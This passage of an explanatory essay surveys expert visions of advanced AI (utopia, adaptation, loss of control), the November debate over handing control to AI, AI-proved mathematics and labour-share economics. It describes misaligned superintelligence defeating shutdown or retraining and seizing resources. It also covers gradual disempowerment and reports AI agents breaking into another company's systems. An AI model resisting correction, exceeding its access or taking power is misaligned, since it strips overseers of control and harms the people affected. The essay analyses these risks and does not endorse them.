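# Utopia, adaptation or loss of control: what experts expect from advanced AI, and what the evidence says

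## What are the three visions, and who holds them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require thought in people, such as writing, translating, programming or proving theorems. A few companies lead the field, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. Their engineers, and the academics and officials who follow their work, see much the same systems but disagree widely about what future ones will bring. Some expect machines that cure diseases and free people from having to work. Others expect many workers to face hard years before society adapts, as it did when motor vehicles replaced horses. A third group expects humans to lose control of the machines permanently.

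All sides refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most mental work about as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to a September 2026 column in the Financial Express. A machine could do most office work and still not meet Hassabis's definition, so two people who predict AGI for the same year may be predicting different events.

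Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, though some writers reserve the word for AI that outthinks all of humanity combined. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, whether or not those goals are good. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or code editor, to reach a goal. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

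### The visions in outline

The utopian vision is that advanced AI will do what people want and bring abundance, health and freedom from necessary work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote its best-known statement, the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amadori and colleagues cite it for the boldest medical hopes, which are doubling the human lifespan and curing or preventing most diseases. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, made an economic version of the case in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Amadori and colleagues read both men as expecting the demand for human labour to disappear, and as discussing a universal basic income and a shift of taxes from labour to capital for that reason. The vision therefore requires successful alignment and a way to share the proceeds, as well as capable AI.

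People who hold the adaptation vision expect AI to displace many jobs but expect economies and institutions to adjust, as they did to earlier technologies. They usually argue that past waves of automation destroyed some occupations, created others and left societies richer. They expect most workers to keep their jobs in altered form, with AI doing part of the work, and the rest to find other work through retraining. Many also think that AI will improve more slowly than its makers claim, or that diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms and society after its invention) will take decades however fast the laboratories advance. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that if AI pushes the prices of existing goods towards zero, people will spend their money on new things, which will create new jobs. Yet he has also speculated that venture capital might be the last occupation left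 to humans, which is in tension with his expectation of new jobs.

The loss-of-control vision is that humans will permanently lose control of AI systems. In the usual argument, companies build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. The system's goals differ from its makers', and because it plans better than they do, it can defeat their attempts to switch it off or retrain it. Most goals require energy and computing hardware, so in time the system diverts resources that people need to live. Some writers imagine a sudden takeover by a system that had behaved well until then. Others describe gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a hostile AI. Governments, firms and armies hand over one decision after another because AI does the job better, until people have little influence left.

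| | Utopian vision | Adaptation vision | Loss-of-control vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable does AI become? | Better than the best experts in most fields | Useful in most jobs, but no full substitute for people | Superintelligent, or good enough that institutions stop needing people |
| How fast? | Years, perhaps a decade or two | Decades, because firms and laws change slowly | Years if AI speeds up AI research; longer on the gradual road |
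| Do humans keep control? | Yes, because alignment works | Yes, through ordinary law, management and markets | No, and they cannot win it back |
| Who gains? | Nearly everyone, provided someone shares the proceeds | Consumers and owners at first, displaced workers later and unevenly | No human group for long |

People who hold the utopian and loss-of-control visions give similar answers to the first two questions but disagree about control. Evidence that AI is improving fast therefore counts against slow versions of the adaptation vision, but it doesn't show which of the other two visions is right. That depends on whether people can control very capable systems, which requires separate evidence.

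### Two published ways to divide the field

Amadori and colleagues sorted expert statements into three "doctrines" that divide the views differently. Their extinction doctrine matches the loss-of-control vision and, despite its name, includes futures in which humanity survives in permanent subjection. Their replacement doctrine covers everyone who thinks AI will take over some, most or nearly all human tasks without ending the economy, the system of sovereign states or the human species. Their dominance doctrine is the prediction that whoever first builds superintelligence will control it and gain overwhelming military and economic power over everyone else. This makes concentrated power a separate vision, in which alignment succeeds but most people may still lose out.

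*The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a preprint by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), places two hopeful essays, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything*, under the replacement doctrine. It groups them with sceptics who expect slow progress because both essays leave the economic and geopolitical order standing. The essays fit only loosely, since the preprint's definition of replacement rules out AI that makes technological breakthroughs by itself, yet the preprint cites Amodei's essay for the prospect of a doubled human lifespan. It also quotes that essay under dominance, for its hope that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage. Amodei appears under extinction as well; he and Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

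The three doctrines work better for classifying arguments than people, since one man appears under all three. Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts hedge, but name Leopold Aschenbrenner (dominance), Eliezer Yudkowsky (extinction) and Yann LeCun (replacement) as relatively clear examples.

It also matters who drew it up. Alex Amadori and Andrea Miotti work for ControlAI, which campaigns on AI risk, and Eva Behrens and Gabriel Alfour work for Conjecture, a London AI company. Nothing suggests that they misreport anyone, but they give no count of opinions to support their claim that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible soon also think nobody could control it without solving alignment first.

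Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* divides the field by what people regard as the risk, and compares manifesto-like texts from three camps. The long-established Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and wants an international halt or strict controls. Andreessen represents the accelerationists, who see growth through technology as the answer to every material problem and regulation as the threat. The Distributed AI Research Institute represents critical AI scholars, who prioritise the present harms of surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias.

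The table above has no column for these critics because they object to its questions. They care less about how capable AI may become than about who is already harmed by it, and they want communities to be free to refuse a harmful system even if it works. Oldenburg and Papyshev complain that each camp treats the future as already fixed and so narrows what governments consider. That seems unfair to the critics, since Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves report that the Distributed AI Research Institute does not regard AI as inevitable. They also rely on one text per camp, which is weak evidence for claims about whole movements. Their scheme leaves out economists who expect a bumpy but ordinary adjustment, which may be why debates that follow it so often sound like a contest between catastrophe and utopia.

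### Where people stood in 2026

Few prominent people hold only one of the three visions, but Jensen Huang comes close. He heads Nvidia, which supplies much of the hardware that AI runs on. The Financial Express column quotes him calling predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and seeing "zero chance" that AI ends the world by 2030. The second claim is narrower than it sounds, since someone who fears loss of control may not expect it by 2030 either. Huang's confidence is also conditional. In *AI #188*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi describes a podcast interview in which Huang treated safety as an engineering problem that the companies will solve, but became a hawk when he supposed they could not.

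LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was long Meta's chief AI scientist, bases his view on what AI still cannot do. In November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026), he pointed to self-driving and robotics, where systems fail at routine tasks that people, even children, can do. Amadori and colleagues group him with Andrew Ng, whom they cite from 2024, among those who expect slower progress. They also include Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the current approach to AI, though he is not optimistic about institutions. In November he backed democratic oversight and complained that ordinary people have little say in which potentially dangerous products companies release. That concern about power sounds more like the critical scholars, even though his doubts about the technology fit the adaptation vision.

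Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is on the other side. When the BBC asked him on 9 September whether the chance of AI killing humans exceeds 10%, he seemed to find that a reasonable estimate. Yoshua Bengio, like Hinton a Turing Award winner, signed both the 2023 statement on extinction and that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Some of the starkest warnings come from inside the companies. In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, noted that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had expressed similar alarm only days before.

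Many of the others hold two visions at once and differ in the weight they give to each. In a July note, Hassabis put AGI a few years away, expected it to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and called for a US-led watchdog. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, finds it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. He has put the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10 to 25%, which is consistent with his having written both a hopeful essay and a fearful one.

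Elon Musk seems to expect both abundance and loss of control. He builds AI because he thinks it can become the greatest source of abundance, and he told *The Economist* in July that humans will lose control in about ten years. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, quotes his old line that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", which implies that they will be well fed but decide nothing. Abundance and loss of control can arrive together, and whether that counts as a good future depends on how much one values being in charge.

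Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in an August manifesto that people overstate the dangers of AI and that the greater danger is a single company or government controlling it. He is close to the optimists on alignment, but Amadori and colleagues would classify his worry about control as dominance.

### The November exchange over control

In November a public dispute broke out over who stays in charge. Altman said AI has "a terrible sales pitch" if curing cancer means people have "to lose all agency and control and voice in the future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Then, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpoge announced a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *Scientific American* reported that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly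 valid.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the result as a sign that superintelligence was close. In an essay two days later he wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". As Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* paraphrases his reasons, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He also strongly believes that AI can give everyone more agency, provided the whole industry leaves its "default path", though he did not say whether Meta is on it.

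On 25 November Mills reported, from unnamed sources, that many Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand some authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters draw an analogy with self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the machine is safer, insisting on a human driver leads to avoidable deaths. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told her the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone who holds it likes it. Ball works for a competitor, but Amodei had already made similar statements. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", and in 2024 he foresaw AI systems leading research and "ordering humans" around.

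Amodei called the charge absurd in a post the same day, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. Autocrats have always promised better and faster decisions, he wrote, and the reply that nobody should trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said his view on automation was mixed and no different in practice from his rivals', and he accused some of them of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

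He defended his earlier remark on autonomous weapons but did not explain the other two. His distinction probably covers the first, since a machine that makes a medical decision does not govern anyone, but it covers the second less well. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds the two questions increasingly hard to separate. The theory of gradual disempowerment explains why: enough delegated tasks add up to delegated power. All three executives reject a handover in principle but disagree about where it would come from. Altman fears people might agree to it, Wang fears they might be unable to prevent it, and Amodei says he would draw the line at political authority.

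### Calls to slow down, and the replies

By then several of the same people, alarmed by the summer's events, had asked for slower development. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by mid-September Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed breaches of their own. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". He wanted development to go as fast as confidence in safety allows, with coordinated slowdowns where necessary. In 2025 OpenAI had aimed for fully autonomous AI research by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, Altman and Pachocki now speak of a "tandem" of humans and machines and want an international body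 that could slow the most advanced work.

Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, the embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general pacing of the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* says the proposal includes government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic says it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks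 authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and careful builders can make the risks very small.

Congressman Greg Casar replied to Amodei that slowing is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei calls the risk very small without arguing for it, and that a company which races ahead to set a good example also makes everyone else race. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals met a "chilly reception" elsewhere. President Trump had already dismissed fears of rogue AI as a hoax, and an 18 September lawsuit alleged that the companies' talk of slowing together breaks antitrust law.

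Much of the argument is about motive. Venture capitalists say the market leaders want a slowdown to protect their lead, and Beijing suspects the same of the United States. But Huang would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Zuckerberg's strategy depends on freely available models. Commercial interest would explain either position, so it is a poor guide to which is right.

Ball's objection is more useful because he concedes so much. Writing for himself in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he wants laws everywhere to keep humans in actual control of AI companies, and he sees a real danger in AI that develops its successors with little or no oversight. But he fears rules that treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect, even though researchers have long used AI this way, or that stop progress in fields such as biomedicine. Amodei also wants limits on unsupervised self-improvement. The two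 men differ over how much ordinary, supervised research such limits would also restrict.

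## What would an aligned-AI utopia look like, and what would have to be true for it?

AI executives disagree about how fast to build advanced AI, but they mostly agree that it could lead to a very good future. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have each described that future in an essay, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has written a book about how people would spend their lives in it. Amodei explains how it could come about, when, and what could get in the way. Altman and Hassabis mostly describe a direction, while Bostrom assumes the technology already exists.

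### Four descriptions of success

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei measures his timeline from the arrival of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. It works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026.

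In the five to ten years after that, he expects biology and medicine to make the progress that human researchers would have made in 50 to 100. He lists prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness and a lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that he had no rigorous method for making the list. The lifespan figure has the weakest support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so he reasons that compressing the twenty-first century's progress into a few years could double it again. But the first doubling came mostly from preventing child deaths, which doesn't slow ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference but still expects the trend to continue.

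He is less sure of AI's benefits outside medicine. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, which he says won't happen by default. He also sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace.

Altman (2025) makes a broader but less detailed claim in *The Gentle Singularity*. He thinks ideas and energy have always been the two basic limits on human progress, and he expects several feedback loops to make both "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. AI would speed up AI research, its earnings would pay for more data centres, and robots would eventually build more robots and chip factories, until intelligence cost little more than the electricity needed to run it. He expects people to still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but society would grow rich so fast that it could consider policies that were impossible to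 consider before.

The July 2026 note by Hassabis, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, is mainly a proposal for testing the most capable models. He also hopes for new drugs, clean energy and advanced materials, and for a point at which resources no longer limit human progress. He puts "perhaps" in front of his comparison with the Industrial Revolution and doesn't show how he arrived at it. He is confident that people can deal with the technical risks if they give themselves enough time, but he says they currently aren't doing so.

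In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well, that human labour becomes obsolete, and that people can redesign human nature. He calls the result a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were "shallow" by comparison, because they handled scarcity and sickness fairly but did not eliminate them. Amodei's future is closer to the shallow kind, since it still has politics, some work and a few persistent cancers.

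### The premises

These futures depend on capable AI, successful alignment and a way to share the gains. They also require that a shortage of intelligence is what holds progress back, since otherwise adding more would change little. Altman proposes solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi complains that Altman writes as if things will turn out fine, when Zvi thinks that by default they clearly won't.

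Some of these premises can fail without preventing a good outcome. If intelligence isn't the main bottleneck, the cures still come, but later. But if alignment fails, people may never get the cures, or may get them after losing all power to make decisions.

### How far does intelligence limit progress?

Amodei treats this question more carefully than the others do. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a world with plenty of intelligence will be limited by something else, and he lists five possible limits. The table shows how they apply to medicine and how he thinks AI might get around them.

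| Limiting factor | How it holds medicine back | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | More experiments in parallel; laboratory methods that replace animal studies |
| Need for data | Measurements are noisy and seldom isolate one effect | Better instruments and better-designed experiments |
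| Intrinsic complexity | Metabolism has so many interacting parts that it is hard to change one predictably | Precise tools, such as gene editing |
| Constraints from humans | Trial rules take time, and people may distrust a treatment that works | Simpler trial systems; public explanation |
| Physical laws | Computation needs a minimum of energy, and chips can hold only so many transistors | Nothing |

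He expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them, except for physical laws, which it can't get around. He rejects both the view that superintelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little because data and society limit the pace of progress.

He expects a large gain because he thinks that with many more talented researchers, biology could produce major discoveries at ten times the present rate. He estimates that about one such discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Successful projects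 were often small and unfashionable, so money probably wasn't the constraint. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue them at the same time.

This is plausible, but it is based on successes. CRISPR looks obvious in retrospect, but many other odd features of bacteria led nowhere, and biologists may have needed experiments rather than cleverness to tell which ones mattered. The people who make repeated breakthroughs may also have better laboratories and more choice of students. Amodei doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, if enough of the work can run in parallel.

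### A worked example: the ten-year drug programme

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with six years of laboratory research and then four years of trials in people (illustrative round numbers). If AI made the laboratory work instantaneous but nobody could shorten the trials, the drug would still take four years. Development would be 2.5 times as fast, and more intelligence in the laboratory couldn't speed it up further.

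Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Here p is 0.6. Research that runs ten times faster gives an overall speed-up of about 2.2, and infinitely fast research gives 2.5. Going from a merely brilliant machine to a godlike one saves about seven months per drug.

Amodei's prediction implies a roughly tenfold speed-up. For a single drug, the whole programme would have to fit into one year, which is roughly the delay he assumes. If the laboratory work still took seven months, the trials would have to finish in about five months.

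Amodei has a reasonable account of how clinical trials could shrink. He argues that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, such as the average cancer drug, which adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect researchers want to detect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

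But a vaccine is quick to test in a pandemic, because many people in the comparison group soon catch the disease. To test whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait to see who develops it. Testing a drug against ageing would take even longer, since ageing plays out over decades. A shorter trial would need a biomarker, a measurable sign in the body that predicts the outcome early and still predicts it when companies design drugs to improve that sign. Amodei thinks reliable biomarkers of ageing may be the most important missing piece. But showing that a biomarker works also takes years of follow-up, unless researchers can use stored samples from older studies. Amodei admits in a footnote that humanity might double its lifespan within the decade and not yet know it.

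Companies could also run fewer trials if cell models, animal models or simulations predicted human reactions better. Fewer treatments that go on to fail would reach trials, and companies would need fewer rounds. Governments would have to agree to simpler procedures, since an AI system can only recommend changes to the law.

The figure of 2.5 applies to one drug, but AI could start hundreds of programmes at once, which helps Amodei's case. A decade would then bring far more drugs than today even if each took four years. But running programmes in parallel doesn't help when one trial must finish before the next can be designed. If 50 years of medical progress consisted of five ten-year programmes, each building on the last, they would take 20 years at four years each and five years at one year each. So the compressed century requires either very short trials or a kind of progress that seldom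 depends on earlier trials. Amodei relies on some of each, since he assumes that "a few tries" will be enough. If AI becomes as capable as he supposes, it seems fairly safe to expect individual drugs to be developed about twice as fast. A tenfold gain is possible, but it depends heavily on how well the drugs work and how governments regulate them.

### AI-assisted science in 2026

Mathematics is the obvious place to look for the effect of intelligence alone, because mathematicians don't need to grow cells or recruit patients. They also have Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof once someone has translated it into code. Altman predicted in 2025 that systems capable of novel insights would likely arrive the next year, and in mathematics they did.

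In May OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and in August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Frustrated specialists who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially claimed that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The results may well be correct, but they are weaker evidence that AI can make progress on problems where people were stuck.

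OpenAI made a bigger claim on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody could show whether a smooth flow can break down. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, by an unreleased system, that a smooth flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the matter as settled but noted the controversy around it, which was partly about credit. According to Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026), OpenAI announced the proof on a call with reporters, while the mathematicians in dispute with it had published proofs that a computer can check.

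OpenAI did supply a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, which supports OpenAI's claim but not the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians were already complaining that laboratories flood the field with papers that are almost impossible for people to read. An advisory panel set up by OpenAI has recommended publishing how companies select problems and paying experts to analyse the results,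 according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The advice on selection seems especially sound, since a list of successes doesn't show how often the model failed.

Later that month OpenAI claimed to have given a rigorous mathematical foundation to Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. This is the first half of another of the seven prize problems. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean code addressed the right question and accepted the proof on 10 November. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not released, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

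Lean checks only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to check that this statement is the real problem. The physicists did that for Yang–Mills. When Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* appeared, no outsider had yet reported doing so for Alpoge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, although the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99%. Alpoge chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admitted he didn't yet fully understand the parts Claude had worked out.

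The best outside support for Amodei's view of intelligence comes from Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem. The AI's proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans" people would have finished the proof by the 1990s. So in this case, a shortage of talent did delay progress. But Witten also thinks the proof is unlikely to change how physicists work. He guesses that the second half of the problem, which might help explain why quarks bind together, is "pretty far off" because the AI would have no comparable earlier work to draw on.

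The speed also has a drawback. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, warned in September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas. If they did, AI would have less work like Balaban's to build on.

The evidence from biology is less clear. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, but a Copenhagen group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Amodei's best example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and he describes it as a narrow tool in a narrow domain. The mathematical results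 are strong evidence that AI is becoming capable enough, but they are much weaker evidence about medicine, where results have to be checked through years of clinical trials rather than with a tool like Lean, which checks proofs.

### Denning's objection to a utopia of automation

In *Three AI Futures*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Peter Denning argues that a utopia of automation is unlikely. He criticizes a book by S.M. Sohn, who imagines automation rising through four levels, from assistants to agents, then to whole companies and finally to government. Sohn expects this to produce food, energy and services at almost no cost without requiring AGI, and expects a universal basic income to prevent unrest.

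Denning replies that each level already exists in part and that the results are poor. Office software often moves work from the service department to the user, so the department looks more productive while everyone else loses time. Automated customer service follows scripts, allows no exceptions and makes it hard to reach a person. Automated organisations also leak personal data and employ fewer specialists to repair the damage. He says better engineering could make such systems more reliable, but a machine can't care about anyone, and people need an institution to care about them if they are to trust it. He expects that AI running large organisations without human oversight would set its own goals and cut off people who don't comply. He therefore thinks Sohn's scheme could plausibly lead to human subjugation.

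A defender of Amodei's version can grant most of this, because his utopia comes mainly from discoveries rather than from automating institutions, as Sohn's does. A vaccine works whether or not its inventor cares about the patient, and a trial can establish that it works. Amodei also doubts that governments will or should hand economic policy over to AI. Denning correctly points out that language models fabricate things, but the Lean proofs suggest that an unreliable model can produce reliable results when a strict checker verifies its output.

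The reply is weaker where AI deals with people directly. Amodei hopes AI will help citizens get every public benefit they are entitled to, but Denning has watched this kind of service deteriorate. Companies give customers bad chatbots largely to spend less on call centres. A more capable chatbot doesn't remove that motive, and it might be better at keeping callers away.

### What would people live for?

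Bostrom's question arises only if everything above goes well. He illustrates it by asking what a greyhound would do with the mechanical lure after finally catching it.

Bostrom separates two problems, which Hammerton (2024) explains in *Deep Utopia*, a review of his book. One, "shallow redundancy", is the loss of paid work. Many people find purpose in their jobs, so losing them would cause "one source of purpose to dry up" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). Bostrom considers this relatively easy to solve. Societies could develop a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation, and he gives historical examples of people who lived that way.

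"Deep redundancy" goes further because even private effort loses its point in a post-instrumental world. People wouldn't need to exercise if tiny machines could condition their bodies overnight, or to study if an AI could write knowledge directly into their brains.

Amodei's answer deals mainly with the shallow problem. He observes that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem bothered by it. He enjoys getting faster at cycling up a mountain even though others are much better at it, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. Altman similarly says that people are built to care about other people and don't care very much about machines. Both points are fair, but cycling up the mountain still makes Amodei fitter, and he has no easier way to get fit. If he could get equally fit overnight without the climb, he would be climbing only for its own sake. That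 may be enough, as it is for people who play chess, but people would then have to do everything for the reason they now pursue hobbies.

Bostrom replies that lives in his utopia could contain enough pleasure and beauty to make up for a loss of meaning. He adds that AI could set people demanding tasks, which he calls "artificial purpose". He also responds to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody in a deep utopia could do. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things that exist, and he builds a theory of meaning that allows for this.

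Hammerton finds Bostrom's discussion rich but unfinished. Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning, which is needed to judge whether pleasure compensates for lost meaning. He also shows that meaning is possible in utopia under one plausible theory, but he doesn't defend that theory against its rivals.

Chace, another reviewer, doubts that the situation would ever arise. Every problem that people solved in the past revealed several new ones, and he expects this to continue. He therefore prefers a "protopia", a very good world that improves a little every day. He admits that the past is an unreliable guide. New problems would also give people a purpose only if people could still help to solve them, and in Bostrom's world the AI would solve them first.

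## Would AI that obeys its owners benefit everyone else?

Even if advanced AI creates abundance, people need some claim on what it produces to benefit, and making AI obey its owners doesn't give them one. If an obedient system runs a factory for shareholders, the workers it replaced will benefit only if the shareholders choose to share the gains or a government makes them. An obedient system may also help a general who owns it plan a coup.

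### How workers can lose in a growing economy

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Workers receive 60% of this (the labour share) and owners of capital receive the rest. AI then doubles output but cuts the labour share to 10%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour share | 60% | 10% |
| Workers' income | 60 | 20 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 180 |

In this example, workers lose two thirds of their income even though the economy's output doubles. They would break even if the labour share were 30%, or if output grew to six times its original level. So a falling labour share doesn't make workers poorer if output grows enough.

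The numbers are only illustrative, but economists have reasons to expect the share to fall. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), it drops towards zero in every standard model in which automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people do and outnumber them, the machines' owners collect most of the income. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that, on the standard view, capital and labour have mostly complemented each other, as a barber and his scissors do. Sufficiently advanced AI would make capital a substitute for labour, so the savings of the rich could widen the gap in incomes.

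With the same numbers, owners could afford to compensate workers for their losses. A tax that took 40 of the owners' 180 units, or 22%, would bring workers back to 60 units. Restoring workers' old 60% share of output would take 100 units, or 56%. Both figures assume that the tax doesn't reduce output, but a 22% rate is not extraordinary. It is less clear whether workers would still have the power to make owners pay the tax.

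### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that they would. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people largely because they need them, and that AI could remove the need in stages:

1. Companies stop hiring junior staff because AI does the work more cheaply, and then dismiss more senior people as the systems improve.
2. Income moves from wages to the owners of AI, computing hardware, land and energy.
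3. Governments collect less tax from workers and more from AI companies and their largest customers.
4. Schools and other public services no longer pay for themselves by making workers more productive, so governments have less reason to fund them.
5. People whose labour nobody needs have little to bargain with, and come to depend on the charity of whoever controls the AI.

Drago and Laine base this on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that earns its money from natural resources has little reason to educate its people. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse, because oil states still need some workers and soldiers, and oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

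Drago and Laine also suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022 it averaged 11.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They would take a rise towards the share that oil provides in some countries, about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, as evidence that the curse has begun. But a government that taxed AI companies heavily to support its citizens would see the same rise, so how it spends the money would be more informative.

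### Does the comparison with oil states hold?

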